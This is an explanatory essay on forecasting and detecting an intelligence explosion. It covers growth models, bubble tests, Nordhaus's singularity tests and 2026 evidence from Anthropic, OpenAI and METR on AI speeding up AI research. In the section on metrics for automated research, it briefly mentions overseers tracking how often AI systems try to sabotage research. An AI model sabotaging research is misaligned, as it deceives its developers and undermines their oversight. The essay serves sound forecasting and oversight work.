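To detect the coming plateau a year before the steepest point of the curve, an observer would have to measure a shortfall of about 10 percent. Individual time-horizon estimates have usually been uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, which is as large as the shortfall when the curve reaches half its ceiling. Averaging over many models would reduce only the errors they don't share.

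Growth that is accelerating gives even less warning. Ord suggests modelling a ceiling in this case by subtracting a braking term that starts out tiny and eventually dominates. If the braking in the worked example has the same form as in logistic growth, the growth rate becomes

g · A^0.39 · (1 − A/K)

The growth rate keeps rising until A reaches 28 percent of the ceiling K, less than two doublings below it. An observer watching for a slowdown would see none before then. The ceiling also limits how high the growth rate can go. If K were 1,000 times the starting level, growth would peak at about 6.5 times its initial rate and never reach the tenfold acceleration.

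### Tests for explosive prices

Economists have a similar problem with speculative bubbles, in which prices rise ever faster. An influential test from Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for multiple bubbles*, uses the equation

y(t) = μ + ρ · y(t−1) + noise

If ρ is 1, the series moves by random steps around a steady drift μ. If ρ is above 1, increases tend to get larger as the level rises, which economists call explosive behaviour. The test estimates ρ over many stretches of the data, with different start and end dates, and picks the stretch with the strongest evidence that ρ is above 1. Researchers therefore don't need to know when a bubble began to use the test. In the S&P 500 share index, it found the well-known booms and collapses, while two other procedures found far fewer.

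A constant ρ above 1 gives only exponential growth, so an AI forecaster would have to apply the test to the logarithm of capability. Steady exponential progress would then give a ρ of 1 with positive drift, and a ρ above 1 would mean super-exponential growth.

Used this way, the test could easily mistake a single step up in the growth rate for an explosion. *Testing for explosive bubbles* (Skrobotov, 2022) reports Robert Sollis's finding that an earlier version of the test gives false alarms when the drift changes partway through the series. On a logarithmic scale, a change in drift is a change from one exponential growth rate to another, like the apparent break in Epoch's index in April 2024. One possible remedy is to estimate the date of the break first and allow for it.

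Skrobotov also describes false alarms in series with long memory, in which the effects of a shock fade very slowly. More data make this problem worse, because the test statistic grows with the length of the series even if nothing explosive is happening. Monschang and Wilfling (2019), in *Sup-ADF-style bubble-detection methods under test*, found that ordinary features of financial markets, such as prices tending to become more volatile after they fall, can also make the true error rate very different from the stated one.

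Direct searches for a finite-time singularity have a similar record. Some analysts fit prices with a curve that oscillates faster and faster as it approaches a critical date, then check whether the gaps between the curve and the data look like short-lived noise. Grobys (2025), in *Log-periodicity*, tested this procedure on artificial price series and found that its error rate was far from the stated one. The usual thresholds assume that no curve has been fitted to the series. A flexible curve absorbs much of the wandering in the data, so the remaining gaps look like short-lived noise too often.

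AI data are also much scarcer than share prices. Phillips, Shi and Yu recommend a minimum length for the stretches, which Skrobotov gives as a share of the whole series: 0.01 + 1.8/√T, where T is the number of observations. For 1,000 observations, the minimum is under 7 percent of the data. For the 17 record-setting models in Epoch's analysis, it is 45 percent, or about eight models, so an acceleration that began with the latest two or three would be hard to detect. The models also came out at irregular intervals, but the equation assumes regular ones.

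Economists have gone further than AI forecasters in designing monitors for continuous use. *Real-Time Monitoring of Bubbles and Crashes* (2023) describes a procedure that tests for a bubble and, after finding one, tests for a crash. Its thresholds are set from an earlier training period, and in simulations its rate of false crash alarms during a bubble stayed under control. The procedure detects a crash by a switch from rising to falling values. AI capability could level off without ever falling, so a monitor for a plateau would have to detect smaller increases.

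Even when a test correctly detects explosive growth, it doesn't identify the cause. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI shares are in a bubble, warns that explosive prices can reflect explosive fundamentals, especially in young technologies. Some economists therefore estimate how much of a price can be explained by fundamentals, such as rents for houses, and test only the remainder. An AI forecaster could similarly subtract the progress that extra chips and staff would have produced anyway and test whether the rest is accelerating. The reliability of the result would depend on how accurately the forecaster estimated what those inputs contribute.

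## Stating in advance what would separate an explosion from a failed model

To find out why AI progress has sped up, a forecaster needs observations that would differ depending on which explanation is correct. The forecaster should write down what each explanation predicts before the data arrive, since it is easy to explain a result after seeing it.

### Faster growth without feedback

Progress can speed up sharply without any help from AI. The formula that researchers use to estimate r from past growth can be rearranged to give the long-run growth rate of software quality:

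g_A = r · g_E

Here g_E is the growth rate of research effort. If developers double g_E, the growth rate of software quality eventually doubles too, so software quality then takes half as long to double.

Suppose λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, as in the earlier worked example, and people do all the research. While research effort doubles every 12 months, software quality doubles every 8.7 months. Developers then raise more money, and effort starts to double every 6 months. The table shows how long each later doubling of software quality takes. In the last column, growth starts at the same rate, but AI takes over all the research, so effort rises in proportion to software quality.

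| Doubling | More spending, no feedback | AI supplies all the effort |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 months | 7.6 months |
| Second | 5.3 months | 5.8 months |
| Third | 4.8 months | 4.4 months |
| Fourth | 4.5 months | 3.4 months |
| Fifth | 4.4 months | 2.6 months |

If developers only spend more, with no feedback, the doubling time settles at 4.3 months. Before that, the first doubling is 21 percent shorter than the old doubling time, and the second is 23 percent shorter than the first. In the explosion, each doubling is 24 percent shorter than the last. The developers who only spend more also stay ahead of those in the explosion for about 20 months, so an observer who saw only the first two doublings could easily mistake their progress for the start of an explosion.

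Under full automation, however, effort grows exactly as fast as software quality. With an r of 1.39, quality would then have to grow 1.39 times as fast as itself to fit the formula. No steady growth rate can satisfy this, so growth keeps accelerating.

Freezing the budget would separate the two cases much sooner. If developers who rely on human researchers stopped adding staff and chips, each doubling of software quality would take about twice as long as the last. Growth in the automated case would keep accelerating because it doesn't depend on adding staff or chips.

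Usually AI supplies only part of the effort. Suppose staff and chips would supply effort H without AI, and AI multiplies that effort by a factor u. In the long run, software quality then grows at r·(g_H + g_u), where g_H and g_u are the growth rates of H and u. A forecaster can subtract r·g_H from the observed growth and attribute the rest to AI.

The share of software growth attributed to AI depends heavily on r. If H doubles every year and software quality doubles every six months, that share is 31 percent when r is 1.39 and zero when r is 2.1, a value some published figures imply. The forecaster therefore has to choose r beforehand, using data from before AI did much of the research. Otherwise, the estimate of r will already include part of AI's contribution.

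### Five explanations for a faster curve

In the table, growth at constant inputs means growth while staff, chips and spending stay the same, or the growth that remains after subtracting the effect of any increase in them. AI research uplift is the factor by which using AI speeds up AI research at constant inputs.

| Explanation | Growth at constant inputs | AI research uplift | Generation time | Agreement between measures | Persistence |
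|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | Rises | Rises with each new system | Falls, or each round brings a larger gain | Good, even on work that people score | The speed-up grows |
| More money and compute | Falls | Little change | Little change | Good | Lasts while inputs keep growing faster |
| One-time gain | Jumps, then falls back | Rises once, if at all | Falls once, if at all | Good where the new method applies | Fades |
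| Faulty measure | No real change | No change | No change | Poor | Ends when testers replace the measure |
| Chance | No lasting change | No change | No change | Poor, unless measures share errors | Ends within a few new systems |

Growth at constant inputs is the most useful column, because the result expected from AI feedback is the opposite of the one expected from higher spending. The other columns are easier to misread. More chips can reduce generation time by shortening training runs, without any feedback, and feedback can increase the gain per round without changing generation time. Observers would still learn a lot from seeing both the length and the gain of each round. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for training on problems with checkable answers.

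A one-time gain can raise growth sharply, but only temporarily. Suppose a new coding tool doubles research effort once, and effort otherwise doubles every year. With the same λ and β, software quality immediately grows 2.6 times as fast. Researchers then use up the easier ideas sooner, so the growth rate is only 31 percent above its old value after one year and 10 percent above it after two. Growth eventually returns to its old rate, with software quality about 2.6 times as high as it would have been without the tool.

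To tell a faulty measure from chance, testers can give the same systems a different kind of test. If the speed-up disappears, the measure was probably at fault. They can also give the old test to the next few systems, and if the speed-up disappears there, it was probably chance.

For a forecast of an explosion from software alone, chips bought with the revenue from better AI should count as extra spending, not as feedback.

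### Four explanations for a slower curve

Progress that falls short of an explosive forecast also has several possible causes.

| Explanation | Growth at constant inputs | AI research uplift | Generation time | Agreement between measures | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak feedback | Falls gradually | Rises too slowly to offset harder ideas | Little change | Good | Lasting |
| Bottleneck | Falls until the scarce input grows | High on many tasks, low overall | Stops falling because one stage is slow | Good | Ends when developers relieve the bottleneck |
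| Ceiling | Falls towards zero, and extra inputs hardly help | May be high, but little remains to improve | May keep falling | Poor if only some abilities are near a limit | Lasts until someone finds a different method |
| Deliberate restraint | Normal for the effort still in use | Falls if developers restrict AI's role | Rises because of pauses and reviews | Public and internal systems may diverge | Ends when the restrictions do |

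A bottleneck is hard to recognise from the share of work that AI does. Suppose every research task is necessary and AI does its share instantly. By Amdahl's law, research then goes twice as fast if that share is 50 percent, ten times as fast at 90 percent, and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. Progress could therefore stay slow for years while automation spreads, then jump when AI takes over the last few tasks. It could also remain slow because AI never becomes able to do those tasks.

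The best test of a suspected bottleneck is to relieve it. If a chip shortage is holding up experiments, doubling the chips should speed up research even if the staff stays the same. If the limit is a ceiling, doubling the chips will make almost no difference. If feedback is weak, research should speed up, but the gain should fade as ideas get harder to find.

If developers deliberately hold back, there should be records of pauses, spending caps or limits on what AI may do. Without such records, restraint is a poor excuse for a missed forecast. A company might also keep developing systems without releasing them, so public data would show a slowdown that hadn't happened inside the company.

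### How far a result should move the odds

A result supports an explanation only if it was more likely under that explanation than under its rivals. In this example, which uses illustrative probabilities, an AI progress curve has risen faster than expected, and an observer gives the five explanations the starting probabilities in the table. Over the next six months, the observer looks for another unusually fast rise in a benchmark index and for faster progress at a developer whose staff, chips and spending have stayed the same.

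| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of a fast benchmark rise | Probability after the rise | Chance of faster progress at constant inputs | Probability after that progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | 20% | 90% | 23% | 60% | 68% |
| More money and compute | 35% | 85% | 38% | 5% | 10% |
| One-time gain | 20% | 70% | 18% | 10% | 11% |
| Faulty measure | 15% | 90% | 17% | 10% | 8% |
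| Chance | 10% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Each explanation's updated probability is its starting probability times the chance of the result under that explanation, divided by the sum of those products for all five explanations. The two results are alternatives, so both updates begin from the same starting probabilities.

The benchmark rise increases the probability of AI feedback only from 20 to 23 percent, because higher spending or a faulty measure would make the rise almost as likely. Even five such rises in a row, treated as independent, would bring the probability to only 30 percent. Faster progress at constant inputs would raise it from 20 percent to about two-thirds. If that progress doesn't occur, the probability falls to about 10 percent.

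The result is strong evidence for feedback only if the inputs really are constant. If uncounted staff or chips raised the chance of seeing the same result under the spending explanation from 5 percent to 30 percent, the probability of feedback would reach only 45 percent. An independent check of the company's accounts could therefore be more useful than another benchmark.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

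In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether an explosion in economic growth is near. In his model, information capital, such as computers and software, keeps improving rapidly. If it can replace labour easily enough (an elasticity of substitution above 1), it becomes an ever larger part of the economy and growth accelerates without limit. In one simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improves by 10 percent a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

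In the 2017 version of his paper, Nordhaus applied the tests to US data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since built a monthly tracker, *Tracking the economic singularity*, based partly on his list.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Ambiguous | Left out: hard to estimate regularly |
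| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Kept |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Kept |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Left out: could go either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive | Kept |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Left out: no regular data |

Nordhaus also set a threshold, defining a singularity as economic growth of more than 20 percent a year. His simulation reaches that rate when capital receives about 80 percent of income. At the recent rate of increase, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The other positive test gives a date more than a century away. Both dates assume that present trends continue, but the model predicts acceleration, so they are better evidence that no singularity was visible in the data than that none could come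 before 2100.

Nordhaus also tested mainly for automated production, which lets machines reproduce themselves, rather than automated research, which lets them improve themselves. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) draws this distinction. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on the 2015 version of his paper, points out that growth in the model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. An intelligence explosion could begin inside AI companies well before it showed up in national statistics.

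Nordhaus's fourth test shows why forecasters need to work out the direction of an effect beforehand. He expected capital to grow ever faster relative to output. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks capital might do so at first, but that the ratio of capital to output would eventually fall because each unit of capital would produce more. Without a prediction of when the fall would begin, someone who believes in an explosion could count either a rise or a fall as support.

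The Stanford lab grades its twelve indicators by fixed rules. It simulates a range for each from its history up to 2019, then compares recent values with that range. A value in the top 20 percent counts as mild evidence of transformation, one in the top 5 percent as strong evidence, and one in the bottom 20 percent as contradictory evidence. On 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

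These rules make it harder to choose a convenient interpretation later, but the lab centres each indicator's range on its estimated 2010 level and deliberately treats a continuing trend as evidence. Capital's share of income was rated strong because it continued its historical rise, even though the rise hadn't accelerated. If indicators had changed only by chance since 2010, two or three of the twelve would still be expected to rate mild or strong. The lab warned in an earlier version of the tracker that its indicators were consistent with a takeoff but not necessarily proof of one.

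US productivity growth in 2025 is an example of the competing explanations. According to Fortune (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent, nearly twice the average of the past decade. He thought earlier investment in AI was beginning to raise productivity, but said that several more periods of strong growth were needed to confirm a trend.

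*AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, gives an estimate of only 1.9 percent. It also cites the economist Jason Furman, who attributes about nine tenths of US economic growth between January and June 2025 to investment in data centres and similar assets. The 2.7 percent figure is weak evidence of feedback because the estimates differ, the inputs rose, and one year is too short to show persistence.

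### Fourteen metrics for automated AI research

Data from inside AI companies would be more direct. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics. Four concern only human oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research. Three of the other ten are tests of AI on research tasks, comparisons of AI with human and mixed teams, and surveys of how much AI contributes to major decisions. The table covers the remaining seven.

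| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a given test result | Large, sustained falls | Better data, or methods that work best in large training runs |
| Speed-ups that staff report | Larger gains | Novelty, or a change in what staff expect |
| How researchers spend their time | Less coding, more directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
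| Number of researchers | Falls | Less funding or a change of strategy |
| Use of compute | More goes to the company's own AI agents | Market conditions, or more efficient training |
| Compute's share of research spending | Rises | Larger training runs, dearer chips or waste |
| What AI may do without approval | More actions | Written rules that don't match practice |

The first metric, software efficiency, can't show what caused a gain, because larger training runs alone can make a method look better. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison of transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In small training runs, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as transformers for the same result. In runs with 30 times as much compute, the transformers' advantage grew to 26-fold, although the method was the same.

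Combining metrics removes some of the ambiguity. A growing company will use more compute for both its own AI agents and its customers. If the agents' share rises relative to the customers', company growth is a less likely explanation. To estimate growth at constant inputs, an observer would also need to combine the efficiency metric with records of staff and research compute.

Even the direction of a metric can be misleading. Researchers may become more valuable while AI can help them but not yet replace them, so a company close to full automation might hire more of them. Many of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that, as Amdahl's law suggests, removing the last human bottleneck could greatly speed up progress while hardly changing the metrics. Companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation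 if they feared government intervention, so Chan and colleagues want third parties to help check the results.

### Why new evidence might not settle the dispute

In July 2025, CSET held a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed. The workshop report describes four:

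- Explosion: AI takes over more and more research and raises productivity by 20 percent at first, then tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold.
- Fizzle: AI takes over more and more research, but the discoveries are too small to keep progress accelerating.
- Amdahl's law: AI takes over some tasks, and the others limit the pace.
- Expanding pie: progress may be very rapid, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

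In the early stages, all four predict that AI will do a growing share of research, so a higher share is poor evidence for any one of them. Better evidence would be whether progress speeds up as that share rises, and whether people keep finding new tasks that AI can't do. CSET also suggests comparing how much compute companies give to experiments designed by people and to those designed by AI, which would show how far the companies trust AI's research judgment.

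According to the report, the matter is unlikely to be settled early, because both the people who expect fast progress and the people who expect a plateau can explain away contrary evidence as temporary. For example, a sceptic might point out that AI systems struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, and a believer could answer that the systems only need better software tools. If AI then automates more tasks, the sceptic could say that those tasks were unusually easy to define and check, and that the next ones will be harder.

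CSET concludes that an explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. It proposes watching how quickly AI advances from engineering to running experiments, then to research ideas and finally to strategy. But evidence about the last stages may arrive only shortly before full automation.

Pessimism about testing is justified for general claims such as "progress will plateau", but more specific claims are easier to test. If a believer in an explosion says that better tools will solve the computer-use problem within a year, and a sceptic says that they won't, we will know in a year which of them was wrong. The result wouldn't settle whether an explosion will happen, but it would show whose account of the bottleneck was better. Several such tests could greatly change the estimated probability of an explosion.

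### How forecasts escape refutation

A forecaster can always move the predicted date, and doing so is sensible when new data arrive, but the old dates should stay on the record with the reason for each change. If the singularity date from a hyperbolic model moves about a year later every year, as it would under exponential growth, the forecaster should also assign a lower probability to hyperbolic growth.

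Forecasters can also protect a forecast by blaming every stall on a bottleneck. For that explanation to count as a prediction, they have to name the scarce input in advance, along with when developers are likely to get more of it and how much faster progress should then become. If developers get more chips and progress stays slow, forecasters can't then blame electricity unless they had already named it too.

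The opposite mistake is to call every gain a trend. Someone who watches twenty benchmarks will often find one that has just sped up. Forecasters can avoid this by naming the benchmarks in advance, saying how many have to speed up and for how long, and reporting all of them. In the spending example, even two doublings of software quality, with the doubling time shrinking at nearly the explosive rate, would not have been enough.

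A forecaster who expects AI feedback could publish a prediction like this one, in which the numbers are again illustrative:

- Dates: the test runs from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028.
- Threshold: the compute needed to reach a fixed test score halves at least three times, and each halving takes at least 15 percent less time than the one before.
- Conditions: research staff and research compute at the company grow by less than 10 percent a year, and the company announces no pause.
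- Scoring: an outside auditor checks the inputs and test scores, under rules for cheating that both sides accept beforehand.

Each side then gives a probability. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the believer says 60 percent and the sceptic says 10 percent, they score 0.16 and 0.81 if the event happens, and 0.36 and 0.01 if it doesn't. One outcome is little evidence of their general accuracy, so they should make many such predictions. They should also agree beforehand when to cancel a question, or the loser may decide that a condition wasn't met.

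### Forecasts that prompt action against what they predict

If a forecast of an intelligence explosion leads governments to restrict AI research, and no explosion follows, the forecast may have been wrong or the restrictions may have worked. Ord lists several possible measures, including limits on how much capability may rise in a month, compulsory pauses at certain levels and bans on some kinds of recursive self-improvement, any of which would slow the growth in AI capability.

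A forecaster can make the prediction conditional on no intervention, but scoring it only when nobody intervenes introduces a bias. Suppose 40 percent of possible futures would contain an explosion if nobody intervened. Governments see warning signs and intervene in three quarters of those futures, but in only a sixth of the others. Among the futures without intervention, 17 percent contain an explosion. A forecaster who said 40 percent would look overconfident, even though 40 percent was the correct probability of an explosion if nobody intervened.

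Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they are predicting what would happen if nobody could intervene or what will happen in the cases where nobody does. Observers can directly score only the second kind of prediction. To test the first, they need evidence from before the intervention, such as AI research uplift and growth at constant inputs. If the forecast also included predicted values for these measures, observers could still test it after a later pause.

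A forecast of explosive progress may also help to fulfil itself by attracting investors, whose money buys more chips and speeds up research. Progress would then accelerate as predicted, but because of the added spending. If the forecast specifies growth at constant inputs, that acceleration would not count as evidence for it.

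## Judging the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most useful evidence would be faster progress at a company whose staff and chips stayed the same, but no AI company has published such a result. Companies publish figures on how much research work AI does and how well. In November 2026, METR, an outside group, published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving.

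### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the Epoch AI scale behind this figure, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI performs large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

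Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks collected from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did. The rise from 1 to 26 percent may look larger than the underlying change. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a small gain in Claude's independence would have been enough for them all to reach it.

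We could not determine the speed of research even from a perfectly accurate index. Suppose that, before AI, 26 percent of research time went to tasks that Claude now leads, 64 percent to tasks on which it collaborates and 10 percent to everything else.

| Effect of AI on the time that tasks take | Speed of research (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| None, because checking AI's work takes as long as doing it | 1.0 |
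| Led tasks take no time, the others as long as before | 1.4 |
| Led tasks take no time, collaborative tasks half as long | 2.4 |
| Led tasks take no time, collaborative tasks a tenth as long | 6.1 |

All four rows fit the published shares. They also leave out the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, which could make the true figure much lower than the one in the table.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday has the same weakness, because it counts eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday, whatever the agent achieves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since January 2025, but that the company's compute had grown significantly. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as these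 measures of activity.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that by October the company's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. The company also asked researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent. When a separate question asked about staff instead, the median answer was 40 percent.

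The staff answer is more informative than the usage figures because it compares AI with something of known value. If 60 percent of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. The true figure could be higher if researchers were reluctant to trade away colleagues, or if they assumed they would still have older agents.

### Anthropic's twofold criterion

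Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the July 2026 version:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
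- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured all of its models' improvement.

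A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI building AI had made progress drastically faster. He also called for a slowdown across the industry, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Amodei's claim and the August finding can both be true. If AI made research 1.7 times as fast, a year's work would take about seven months, which many people would call drastic even though the speed had not doubled.

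Anthropic's finding was also open to doubt. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the company's previous Risk Report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion. That report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and the coarseness of its answers. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

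METR then reviewed the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in the same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

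Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate how much its AI is speeding up its research. It is preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear of a speedup. But Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that the company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time it crosses the threshold, which is a reason to delay crossing it.

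### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

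METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is the 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) rise in the growth rate of Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

That interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it made other reasonable choices. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is an artefact.

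A third possible reason is that Anthropic gets more out of AI than other developers. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, but OpenAI's own index has risen only slightly faster than Epoch's public one. This suggests that heavy use of AI need not double a company's pace, though the evidence is weak because the two scales may not match exactly.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that is right, whether Anthropic meets its criterion depends on what the company compares the current pace with. The table attributes 80 percent of the added speed to AI and 20 percent to other causes, so at twice the old pace, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace and other causes add 0.2 times.

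| Current pace (old pace = 1) | Pace without AI's help | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

METR's central estimate is that progress is twice as fast as before but only 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. The first figure roughly meets the policy's first condition, but the second falls short on the comparison Anthropic made in August. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, concludes from the policy that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable because the policy asks only that the acceleration be plausibly due to AI. However, the policy also compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate in the past, whereas METR used an average over nineteen months and warns that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. With a faster baseline, the ratio would be below 2.

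Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80 percent. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other companies a roadmap for going faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

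### From researchers' productivity to the pace of progress

In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Cotra argues that a 12-fold gain in productivity is consistent with a doubling of progress.

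She argues that capabilities grow because developers use more training compute and find better algorithms. If each had contributed half of the growth and compute kept growing at its old pace, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress with labour alone takes nine times as much labour, since 9^½ = 3. The table applies the same assumptions to other figures.

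| Gain in labour | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (from OpenAI's staff answer) | 1.3 times as fast | 1.1 times as fast |
| 4-fold | 2 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| 9-fold | 3 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 12-fold (Anthropic's polls) | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |

Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, which gives her a range of 4 to 9. She then raises her estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner.

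Her estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that staff report in polls, but the match depends on how much weight she gives labour. If labour counted for a third and compute for two thirds, as their shares of development costs suggest, she would need a gain of 8- to 27-fold before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. The polls are also weaker evidence than their agreement with her model suggests, because people find it hard to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

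Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition, under which AI speeds up labour fourfold if a company would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance and have its technical staff do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. According to the article, Mythos was very unlikely to have reached that level, although staff had reported a fourfold gain. If staff overstated that gain, the later 12-fold figure is probably too high as well.

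### What agents can do alone

An AI system can save researchers a lot of time without being able to carry out a project itself. Models are already good at repeating existing research. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data of a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper doesn't require a model to choose a question or judge whether the answer matters.

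In September, OpenAI published a chart of how often agents succeeded at real research tasks its researchers gave them between January and July, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones. The company said that success had generally increased, but Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, read the results as flat and was sceptical of recursive self-improvement.

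Newer data count against a plateau. OpenAI estimates that agents working alone improved as follows:

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If success falls with task length along the kind of curve that METR uses, these figures imply a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is a doubling about every five months. The estimate is rough because it uses only two groups of tasks and extends the curve below both of them. Researchers may also have given the agents different kinds of work as the agents improved.

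Naam's other argument, that AI's horizons are much shorter on real research than on METR's tests, holds up better. In June, METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, about five times the rough October figure from OpenAI's own tasks. The agents succeeded alone at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

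People still contribute a lot even when agents succeed. In the six months before September, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. METR also heard at Anthropic that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone. So AI could be speeding up research substantially even though agents often fail when they work alone. METR did see signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

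### Spending, one-time gains and pauses

Anthropic has been using more compute, but this would make progress speed up only if compute grew faster than before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is among METR's strongest findings, because a company can measure its training compute much more reliably than its productivity. The finding doesn't cover compute used for experiments, which can speed up algorithmic progress.

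METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in speeding up progress in late 2025. According to Rodriguez, METR reasons that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

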